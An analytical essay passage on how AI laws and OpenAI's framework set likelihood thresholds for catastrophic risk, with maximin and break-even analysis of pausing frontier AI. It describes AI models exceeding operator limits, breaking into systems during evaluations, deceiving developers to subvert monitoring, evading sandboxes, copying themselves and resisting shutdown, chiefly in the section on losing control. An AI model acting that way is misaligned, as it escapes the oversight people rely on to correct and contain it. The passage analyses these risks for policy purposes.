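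New York's RAISE Act now uses the same wording. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states define the term identically. An earlier New York bill had a stricter test, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, a developer could have dismissed a one-in-three chance of disaster under that bill because it fell below 50 per cent, but the new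 definition has no such threshold.

Both states also require a developer to report that its model deceived it if the deception was meant to subvert monitoring, occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This standard requires a comparison but doesn't set a level of risk either, since a risk that doubles from one in a million is still only two in a million.

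The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so anyone who applies it needs some view of both. For the most capable general-purpose models, it addresses "systemic risk", which includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But it doesn't specify how probable such an effect must be to count. The accompanying code of practice calls for developers to estimate the probability but lets them do so in words, such as "unlikely".

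### What OpenAI means by a plausible harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, sets a much higher threshold for harm than the American laws. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI gives its closest attention to a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.

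This is a judgment about the quality of the evidence, and it resembles Shue's view that people should take a disaster seriously when they understand the process that would cause it. But Shue also required that the preconditions of that process were being met. Without that requirement the test is weak, because even Manson's story about carbon cuts and dictatorship describes a causal pathway.

OpenAI makes up for some of this with capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it gives people with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Testers can check whether a model can do these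 things, and so whether one precondition of a disaster holds.

The same capability level can carry very different probabilities of harm, although a capability threshold is easy to mistake for a probability threshold. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen. For an attack to happen, someone must ask for the help, get past the safeguards and succeed in the laboratory. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. With the same model capability but a 1 in 100 chance at each step, it is one in a million. OpenAI says that it evaluates how likely severe harm is once a model is in use, and that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its criteria for tracking a capability contain no figure for that likelihood.

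| Text | Wording | Scale of harm | Kind of likelihood judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Quality of evidence, and a ruling that the risk is not too improbable, at no stated level |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects; risk as probability combined with severity | No figure | Quality of evidence, and an estimate that may be a number, a range or a word |
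| OpenAI, criteria for tracking | "Plausible", meaning an identifiable causal pathway | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Quality of evidence |
| OpenAI, capability thresholds | A "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm | As above | Comparison |

Requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude a danger for a reason unrelated to its likelihood. OpenAI lists several capabilities that matter for losing control of an AI system only as "Research Categories", which do not yet meet its criteria. They include acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and what it calls autonomous replication and adaptation, which means surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources. For long-range autonomy and replication, OpenAI says its accounts of how harm would come about are not yet mature enough. That is a reason to do more research,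 which OpenAI says it will do, but it does not show that the harm is improbable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic on the forum LessWrong worries that the approach puts off dealing with dangers until it is too late. The critic agrees that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but doubts that mass persuasion by AI is one of them, because the people it had persuaded would not want to undo it.

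A dispute in early 2026 depended on the wording of one precondition in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model at the High level in cybersecurity, safety experts accused the company of omitting required safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if the cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. On OpenAI's reading, a capability counts as absent until somebody demonstrates it, so a company with poor tests would need fewer safeguards.

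OpenAI took the opposite approach with a later model, Astra. In August 2026 it said its preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it paused some of its work in response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September, after more tests, the company believed the model did meet the threshold. Acting on what one "cannot rule out" is the reverse of dismissing something as too improbable to count, and it makes people more careful when they know less. This works well for a capability, because further testing can show fairly soon whether the model has it. It would work badly if applied directly to catastrophes, because almost nobody can rule one out, and the company would be back with Manson's rule against anything that is merely possible. The Next Web's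 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is revising the framework, so the wording may soon change.

### Whether expert alarm is enough

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and the right to life. They acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus about the danger, and they class it with risks whose existence scientists dispute, rather than those that scientists accept as possible but cannot quantify.

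They justify regulation without conclusive evidence by relying on the Anti-Catastrophe Principle from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this principle, precaution is legitimate when people face a potentially catastrophic risk "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". Sunstein thought regulators could then demand less evidence that the damage was probable, though he still wanted them to choose the cheapest effective measures.

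Druzin and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence: an account of how a catastrophe could happen, drawn mainly from Bostrom, and testimony. In the account, an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not achieve its goal if they did. It might also improve its own intelligence in faster and faster cycles. As testimony, they cite public warnings signed by prominent researchers and a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher, but their footnote for that figure also cites a second survey, so the two answers may not come from the same people.

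Druzin and colleagues rest most of their legal argument on this testimony. They write that because many leading experts are worried, "the level of alarm meets the threshold" for threats of serious or irreversible damage in international law. That threshold concerns alarm and does not mention probability. Several of the rulings they cite also concern the grounds for a belief. A tribunal on the law of the sea held in 2011 that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The appeal body of the World Trade Organization allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources". A judge could apply either test without estimating a probability.

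Even so, the experts' estimates matter more than this suggests. If the same experts had put the chance of extinction at one in ten billion, hardly any of them would be alarmed and the argument would have little force. Yet the risk would still be "non-zero", which is the point on which Druzin and colleagues say there is general agreement. Their argument must therefore depend on their stronger claim that the chance is "non-trivial", meaning that extinction is probable enough to count. The surveys support that claim, but it doesn't set a fixed threshold. The argument would presumably still hold if the experts had said 1 per cent, and perhaps 0.1 per cent, but it doesn't specify how low the estimate would have to be for it to fail.

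The surveys are also hard to reconcile with a principle for risks that have no assignable probabilities. If the answers are good enough to set a lower bound of 10 per cent on the chance, a government should play safe on expected utility alone whenever the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain, because p* would be below 10 per cent. If the answers are too poor for this, they are also weaker support for the alarm. Hopster's suggestion that probabilities be treated as unclear rather than absent helps here too, because the numbers may be bad measurements and still be a sign that informed people do not find the danger fanciful.

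Experts' worries are better evidence when the experts reached them independently. If a hundred engineers think a bridge might fall, their agreement is strong evidence if each of them inspected it, but it adds little if one inspected it and the other ninety-nine read her report. Similarly, researchers who fear extinction because they have read Bostrom's argument about goals and off switches add only a little to the argument itself.

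Druzin and colleagues quote critics who deny that the alarm has any basis. The legal scholar John McGinnis says there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk, while its benefits are certain, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed an earlier Californian bill as a response to "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Druzin and colleagues answer the call for proof by quoting a representative of small island states, who said of climate change in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is a good reason not to insist on proof, but someone frightened of phone masts could say the same, so it cannot show that a danger is realistic.

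### A threshold that nobody can apply

The philosopher Tom McClelland discusses a different danger, that companies might create AI systems that suffer. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), he considers the proposal that people should take precautions for any AI with a significant probability of sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He says this means setting "a probability-threshold for when precautionary measures kick in". He objects that nobody can apply such a threshold, because researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether a machine could be conscious at all, so any estimate has a large margin of error. If the threshold were 1 per cent and the evidence allowed anything from 0.1 to 20 per cent, nobody could say whether an AI system met it.

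If he is right about precaution in general, people who fear an AI catastrophe have the same problem, because their estimates are about as far apart. Besides the survey figure of 10 per cent, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative general AI by 2043. If that estimate is right, the chance by 2043 of a catastrophe that requires such AI is at most 0.4 per cent. A regulator with a threshold of 1 per cent would therefore act on the survey figure but not on the paper's estimate.

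But McClelland assumes that precaution needs a threshold and doesn't argue for it. Jonathan Birch, whose account of precaution he is discussing, declines to give a number and asks whether a chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". The answer can depend on what is at stake and how burdensome the precautions are. A wide range of probability estimates is also harmless if the whole range falls on one side of the relevant threshold.

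McClelland then considers a rule that avoids estimates. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on potentially conscious AI, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza would avoid creating systems whose consciousness is uncertain. To apply such a rule, people need only know whether they are certain that a system is or is not conscious. McClelland objects that they cannot agree even on this, because some are confident that current language models are not conscious and others think the question is open. The corresponding rule for catastrophe would be to build nothing unless everyone could rule out disaster. The Chamber of Progress thinks that the disasters are already ruled out, while Druzin and colleagues do not, and they could not use the rule to settle their disagreement.

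McClelland's own solution is more helpful. To be sentient, an AI must be conscious and must also have "valenced" states, ones that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Research may never settle whether an AI is conscious, but ordinary research can make progress on whether it has valenced states. If it has none, it is not sentient, and nobody needs to decide whether it is conscious. McClelland compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. They lack the cells for telling colours apart, so the answer is no, whether or not they are conscious.

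The same method works for some AI catastrophes. If a system cannot do anything for more than a few minutes without help, people don't need a theory of its goals to dismiss the fear that it will take over the world. This is the best use of capability thresholds. But the method can only rule catastrophes out. McClelland admits that if an AI probably does have valenced states, anyone applying a precautionary principle still has to judge how likely it is to be conscious, which is the original difficulty. Likewise, as AI systems pass more capability tests, the tests rule out fewer disasters, and reassurance has to come from conditions that are harder to check, such as what the systems would do if nobody could stop them.

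### From exceeding permission to losing control

Shue's test is easier to apply to one link of a chain at a time. The chain below combines the capabilities OpenAI lists with Druzin and colleagues' account.

| Link | How it could happen | Whether the preconditions are being met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model acts outside the limits its operators set | A forbidden step helps it complete its task | Yes |
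| 2. It keeps going for a long time without human direction | It plans, checks its results and tries again | Yes, for days at least |
| 3. It works against monitoring and correction | Oversight would interrupt what it is doing | Partly, since the skills exist but a lasting aim of this kind is disputed |
| 4. It copies itself, acquires resources and survives attempts to shut it down | It spreads its code across many computers | Unproven as a complete sequence |
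| 5. It improves itself faster than people can supervise | Each version helps to design a better one | No, according to OpenAI |
| 6. People cannot regain control, and a catastrophe follows | Its goals conflict with human survival | Unknown |

Axios and Fortune report that in 2026 models from leading laboratories broke into real systems during evaluations, and that some of them operated on their own for days. The first two links therefore no longer rest on theory, since there are now reported cases of models exceeding their limits. A critic can still object that these cases are a long way from extinction.

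The third link begins to rely on interpretation rather than observation. A model that gets through a barrier because it blocks a task may stop when the task is finished, while a model that treats human oversight as an obstacle to its goals in general would not. Either could produce the same action. McClelland raises a similar problem about apparent signs of preference in language models, which may only be imitating their training data or playing a role. OpenAI explains how the second link could lead to the third. It warns that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong cyber skills might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that confine it, and so compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. The process is understood in outline, but nobody can yet say how often a model would have a reason to start it.

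On the fifth link, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Druzin and colleagues concede that the process might never become explosive, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. However, the chain may not need this link, because a system that had copied itself onto enough computers could be very hard to remove even if it never became any cleverer.

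The last link is still conjecture. It is based on Bostrom's argument that a system with almost any goal would resist being switched off and would want more resources, and on the difficulty of specifying a goal that is safe to pursue without limit. Druzin and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. They call such stories cartoons that make their point by exaggeration. The point may be sound, but the story does not describe an observed process or show that real systems pursue a single fixed goal in this way.

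Putting numbers on the links does not help much. If the first two are certain and each of the other four has a chance of between 20 and 80 per cent, given the links before it, the chance of the whole chain is between 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or roughly 0.2 to 41 per cent. That range is so wide that a regulator would be no better able to apply a threshold than before. It also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, including any that skip the fifth link. Confirming the first two links does raise the estimate. If each had previously seemed as likely as not, confirming both would make the whole chain four times as likely, but the later links would be as uncertain as before.

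Whether the chain passes Shue's test depends on how much of a process people have to understand. Nobody has watched the West Antarctic ice sheet collapse either, but its collapse passes because the warming that could cause it is under way. By that standard, losing control of an AI system looks realistic, since its early stages have also begun. But scientists have tested the physics of melting ice in many other settings, whereas the claim that capable systems will resist human control depends largely on an argument about what a rational agent would do. Someone who requires every stage to be as well understood as melting ice will stop accepting the chain at the third or fourth link. They should then say what evidence about those links would change their mind, because evidence about the sixth would come too late to act on.

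## Whether decisions about advanced AI meet the conditions for maximin

Suppose a regulator accepts that losing control of an AI system is a realistic danger, and must decide whether to let developers keep training more capable frontier models or make them pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

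Under Gardiner's first three conditions, the regulator could follow maximin if they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what continuing development could add, and would otherwise risk an outcome that people can hardly accept. Human extinction is such an outcome if anything is. But maximin also requires an alternative that does not risk extinction, so the regulator has to work out what a pause would guarantee.

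### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists.

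Surveys usually give lower figures than these insiders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a large 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other.

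| Group | Outcome | Median | Spread or mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0 to 1% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% | Mean 50.5% |

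The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers may be unrepresentative too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" point of view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers reply that four versions of the extinction question produced similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other, and that 95 per cent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The completion rate is good evidence that the questions did not drive sceptics away halfway through, but it does not account for people who, like Dietterich, never started. Only 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part.

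The regulator needs the probability of catastrophe if development continues, and none of these figures is quite that. Most respondents were predicting what will happen, including whatever governments do about it, so somebody who expects a successful pause could give a low estimate and still think that continuing would be very dangerous. Williams's figure is closer because it is conditional on nobody intervening.

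### Whether to discount the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify one. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, which nobody has seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems with extinction. That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record on other questions.

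A good forecasting record would not help much, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure of telling from their scores which forecaster is better. The examiner could not realistically detect a forecaster who habitually gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1 per cent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

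The legal scholar Matthew Tokson replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), arguing that experts can use precedents to estimate the probability of each part of the problem and then multiply the results. One precedent is that AI systems already outperform people at chess and many other narrow tasks, which bears on whether they will do so in general. Another is that some systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. A third is that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

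These precedents show that the estimates are not arbitrary, but they hardly narrow the range. The history of extinctions suggests that a less capable species may do badly, but it does not indicate how likely an AI system is to compete with people as an animal would. Multiplying rough probabilities along the chain from exceeding permission to catastrophe gave results from 0.2 to 41 per cent. Tokson also overstates the agreement among experts when he writes that a majority put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey, a majority did so for only one of the four wordings of the question.

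Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of extinction risk from AI deserve a sharp discount. This satisfies Gardiner's likelihood condition for maximin, yet they draw the opposite conclusion from his and tell governments not to restrict AI development. The lack of a reliable probability doesn't favor continuing development over stopping it. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this compares two likelihoods of the same unprecedented event and has no more past cases or theory behind it than the estimates they reject.

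Their better argument is about political legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimates behind them. It is fair to demand this of a government that wants to stop a company from releasing a model. But the company would also be imposing a risk on people who could reasonably reject it, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not explain why that needs no justification.

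Even if we sharply discount the numerical estimates, we still know something about the likelihood. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but also called 10 per cent within a decade not unreasonable. Sceptics have specific evidence too. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a virus to wipe out humanity. He told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that if one piece of the process is out of place, "the whole thing collapses". That lowers the probability of one route to extinction, though nobody knows by how much.

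### What a pause would give up

At first, the small-gain condition seems impossible to meet, because Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) mentions cures for humanity's worst diseases as a possible gain. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025) notes that most governments now see innovation as the way to raise productivity, which it calls the most important driver of long-run welfare.

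The usual answer is that a temporary pause only delays these gains, much as people in Gardiner's climate example would get their luxuries two years later. This is persuasive for growth in a rich country but less so for medicine, because a patient who dies during the pause gets nothing from a drug that arrives afterwards.

Even so, the loss could be small relative to extinction. Suppose continuing would bring forward treatments that save a million lives a year, and a pause lasts five years. If AI turns out to be safe, pausing will have led to 5 million deaths that the treatments would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. If lives are all that count, the break-even probability g/(g + L) is about 0.06 per cent. If the treatments would save ten million lives a year, it is about 0.6 per cent. Nobody could say they care "very little, if anything" about 5 million deaths,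 so Rawls's version of the condition fails. Gardiner's version, which requires only that people care relatively little, arguably holds. But the regulator then has to judge that the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that five years are enough to remove the danger. If developers then resume with the same methods and still don't know how to control the result, the pause will only have delayed both the cures and the catastrophe. A regulator who wants to eliminate the worst case must extend the pause until somebody knows how to build such systems safely, which might take fifty years. It is easier to argue that people give up little when the pause is short, but harder to say what it guarantees them in return.

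Economists have a more exact account of when waiting is worthwhile. Kaivanto cites work by Arrow and Fisher (1974) on whether to develop a wilderness. Development is irreversible, but a wilderness preserved today can still be developed next year. Keeping that option open is valuable if people expect to learn something in the meantime. Kaivanto points out that it may be worth nothing if they expect no better evidence soon. The case for an AI pause therefore depends on whether safety research would make progress during it. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger said that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A pause would give them time to find one, but they might need more capable models to test it on.

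### When the pause is dangerous too

This example assumes that a pause is perfectly safe and brings neither gain nor loss. Continuing brings a gain g of 50 units of utility if it goes well, and a loss L of 950 if it ends in catastrophe. The break-even probability is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. Maximin favours the pause, and so does expected utility if the probability of catastrophe, p, is above 5 per cent. The median answer in the 2023 survey was also 5 per cent, so about half of those researchers would be on each side of the break-even point if their answers could stand for p.

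A pause might also lead to catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worries that a company may hesitate to slow down because a rival could carry on, as Financial Express reports. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead, the danger may increase. Kaivanto cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams racing to develop a technology skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. A pause could also leave people without an AI system that would have helped them stop a pandemic.

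Let q be the probability that a pause ends in a catastrophe just as bad.

| Option | Without a catastrophe | With a catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +50 | −950 | p |
| Pause | 0 | −950 | q |

The expected utility of continuing is (1 − p)g − pL, and that of pausing is −qL. Pausing is at least as good if

(p − q)L ≥ (1 − p)g.

The left side is what pausing saves by making a catastrophe less likely. The right side is the gain it gives up, multiplied by the chance that this gain would have arrived. Solving for p gives

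p ≥ (g + qL)/(g + L).

With q at 2 per cent, the lowest p that justifies a pause is (50 + 19)/1,000, or 6.9 per cent. The table below gives the lowest p for other values of q and for two smaller gains.

| Chance q of catastrophe under a pause | g = 50 | g = 5 | g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 10% |

If the pause is safe, the required p falls to zero as the gain does, but if the pause is dangerous, p must be at least q, however little people care about what AI could add. The regulator then has to compare the two likelihoods even when the small-gain condition is met.

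Maximin cannot make this comparison because both options now have the same worst outcome, −950. Phillips-Robins notices this problem with pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst case and maximin gives no guidance. The usual way of breaking such ties is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are +50 for continuing and 0 for pausing, so it favours continuing. It would do so even if continuing had a 90 per cent chance of ending in extinction and pausing had a one-in-a-million chance.

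A regulator who follows maximin would therefore order a pause if it were perfectly safe, but reverse the order on learning that it carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe. The result also depends on the two catastrophes being equally bad. If the catastrophe under a pause would leave a few survivors, maximin again favours pausing. If the careless rival's system would cause more suffering before the end, maximin favours continuing. Few people would want to decide the future of AI on such small differences between two catastrophes while ignoring how likely each is.

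### Calling the pause's catastrophe unrealistic

A follower of Gardiner can reply that the realism condition lets the regulator disregard remote possibilities, including a catastrophe under the pause. Maximin then favours pausing, as before.

But the regulator needs a reason to exclude that catastrophe and keep the other. If the test of realism is a probability threshold, the reason has to be that p is above the threshold and q is below it, so the regulator still compares likelihoods, but does so in the filter. The threshold also creates the usual jump, since maximin switches from pausing to continuing as soon as q crosses it.

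Shue's test is whether people understand the process and whether its preconditions are being met. It avoided probabilities in other cases, but it does not help much here. A rival's system would escape control in the same way as the system that the regulator stopped, by evading oversight, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. Anyone who understands this process well enough to fear it in one laboratory must accept that it could happen in another. If a capable rival exists and intends to carry on, the preconditions are being met as well. To exclude the rival, the regulator would have to say that it is too far behind to build such a system, which is a judgment about likelihood.

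A worldwide pause that inspectors could verify would be different, because nobody would be training frontier models and a precondition of the disaster would be missing. The regulator could then dismiss the rival without estimating anything. But no single company or government can order such a pause, so the option that best satisfies Gardiner's conditions is not available to them.

### Three cases against precaution

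Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, considers how American agencies should assess catastrophic risks and rejects the precautionary principle in favour of benefit-cost analysis. He thinks that uncertainty without probabilities makes no sense in practical policymaking. A person waiting to cross a road can refuse a bet but still has to decide whether to cross, and either choice implies some view of the danger. Restricting the precautionary principle to plausible catastrophes would not avoid the need for probabilities, he argues, because nobody can set the level of plausibility properly without numbers, and then "we might as well use the numbers" for a benefit-cost analysis.

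The tie between two unsafe options supports Phillips-Robins. His claim about implied probabilities is weaker, for the same reason that Harsanyi's was. A regulator who orders a pause could be putting p at 5 per cent or more and q at zero, or p at 14.5 per cent or more and q at 10 per cent, so we can't infer either figure from the decision. Phillips-Robins would presumably answer that the regulator should write both figures down. That is good advice, but if the regulator can honestly say only that p is between 0.4 and 50 per cent, the analysis will not produce a decision when the required figure is 6.9 per cent.

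He partly concedes this, because fat tails and tiny chances of enormous benefits can distort the results. He wants agencies to begin with the numbers, treat them as suggestive, and support them with a convincing argument in words. For AI, the decision would have to rest mostly on that argument, which would presumably include considerations that defenders of precaution appeal to, such as the fact that extinction is irreversible.

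Kaivanto is less hostile to precaution. He argues that a weak precautionary principle and a weak "innovation principle", which tells regulators to count the cost of blocking a new technology, are two results of one calculation. The regulator has imperfect evidence about whether the technology is harmful, and can make the mistake of stopping a harmless technology or of allowing a harmful one. Kaivanto compares the expected costs of these mistakes. With a safe pause, the ratio in the notation above is

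(1 − p)g / pL.

If the ratio is low enough, the regulator should stop the technology without waiting for more evidence, and if it is high enough, they should allow it at once. Between those thresholds, they should wait and monitor. When scientists cannot tell harmful from harmless technology at all, the middle range disappears and the regulator should stop the technology whenever the ratio is below one. The ratio equals one when p is g/(g + L), so in that extreme case his model gives the same answer as the break-even formula.

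He also allows for precautions that create dangers, which raise the ratio and weaken the case for stopping. If p is 10 per cent and the gain and loss are 50 and 950, a safe pause gives a ratio of 0.47, while a pause with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe gives 0.67. With the riskier pause, precaution is still better if the evidence is useless, but a regulator with fairly good evidence might do better to wait for more.

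But Kaivanto doesn't think the model can settle the question of frontier AI. General-purpose models have so many possible uses, by careless and malicious people as well as sensible ones, that nobody can list all the costs the calculation needs. He also expects people to dispute the model in practice. When people stop trusting the science, those who see a ratio below one will want to shut down AI development, and those who see a ratio above one will want to lift every restriction. Public debate about AI in 2026 has looked much like this.

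Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, accepts that AI is a case of uncertainty but draws a different conclusion. AEI (2024) had already published her argument that risk-management frameworks derived from the precautionary principle do not suit generative models. These frameworks assume that people can identify harms in advance, which she thinks is impossible for systems that keep adapting and that people use in unpredictable ways. Since some harm is inevitable, she would make rules for particular uses, provide redress for people harmed, and rely more on insurance.

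This makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, because the customer can sue and the insurer can pay, but extinction would leave no customer or insurer. Howell's proposal works for harms that people can recover from, and the grave-risk condition is about harms they can't recover from. But if nobody can list the outcomes in advance, as Howell assumes, the regulator also cannot identify the worst case of either option, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use maximin.

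### The best defence of precaution

Tokson defends precaution by appealing directly to maximin. He argues that policymakers should follow it when a technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, and that AI is a prime example. As a small step in this direction, he recommends SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. But such requirements cannot rule out a catastrophe, so the worst case is the same with or without the bill. If complying costs anything, the tie-break therefore favours having no bill.

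Tokson's conclusion is more convincing without maximin. Suppose a safety rule leaves developers and their customers 0.5 units worse off, a hundredth of the gain from continuing. With g at 50 and L at 950, preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 units, so the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least 0.05 percentage points. The regulator has to judge only that the rule would lower the chance by that much, and doesn't have to know whether the chance is 3 per cent or 30. They may learn more about the size of the reduction from how the rule works than from any survey of experts.

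This also answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. By that standard, nobody would buy a fire door, because it is useless in a building that never catches fire. A safety rule that imposes little burden can be worth having because of a danger that nobody can measure.

Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, combine this sort of break-even analysis with an argument for flexibility. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution, given the potential for "near-existential harm". But they would treat each regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in. Maximin doesn't allow for this, because it is a rule for choosing once between fixed outcomes. A regulator who follows Gibson and Tang could begin with cheap rules, prepare for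 a pause, and order one later if tests showed that models were getting harder to control.

A full pause is harder to defend this way, because it gives up all of g and reduces the chance of catastrophe only by p − q. Its supporters can strengthen their case without knowing p by lowering q. Coxon called for more coordination between AI companies, and an agreement that kept rivals from racing ahead would lower q. If it reduced q from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the p needed to justify a pause would fall from 14.5 per cent to 6.9 per cent.
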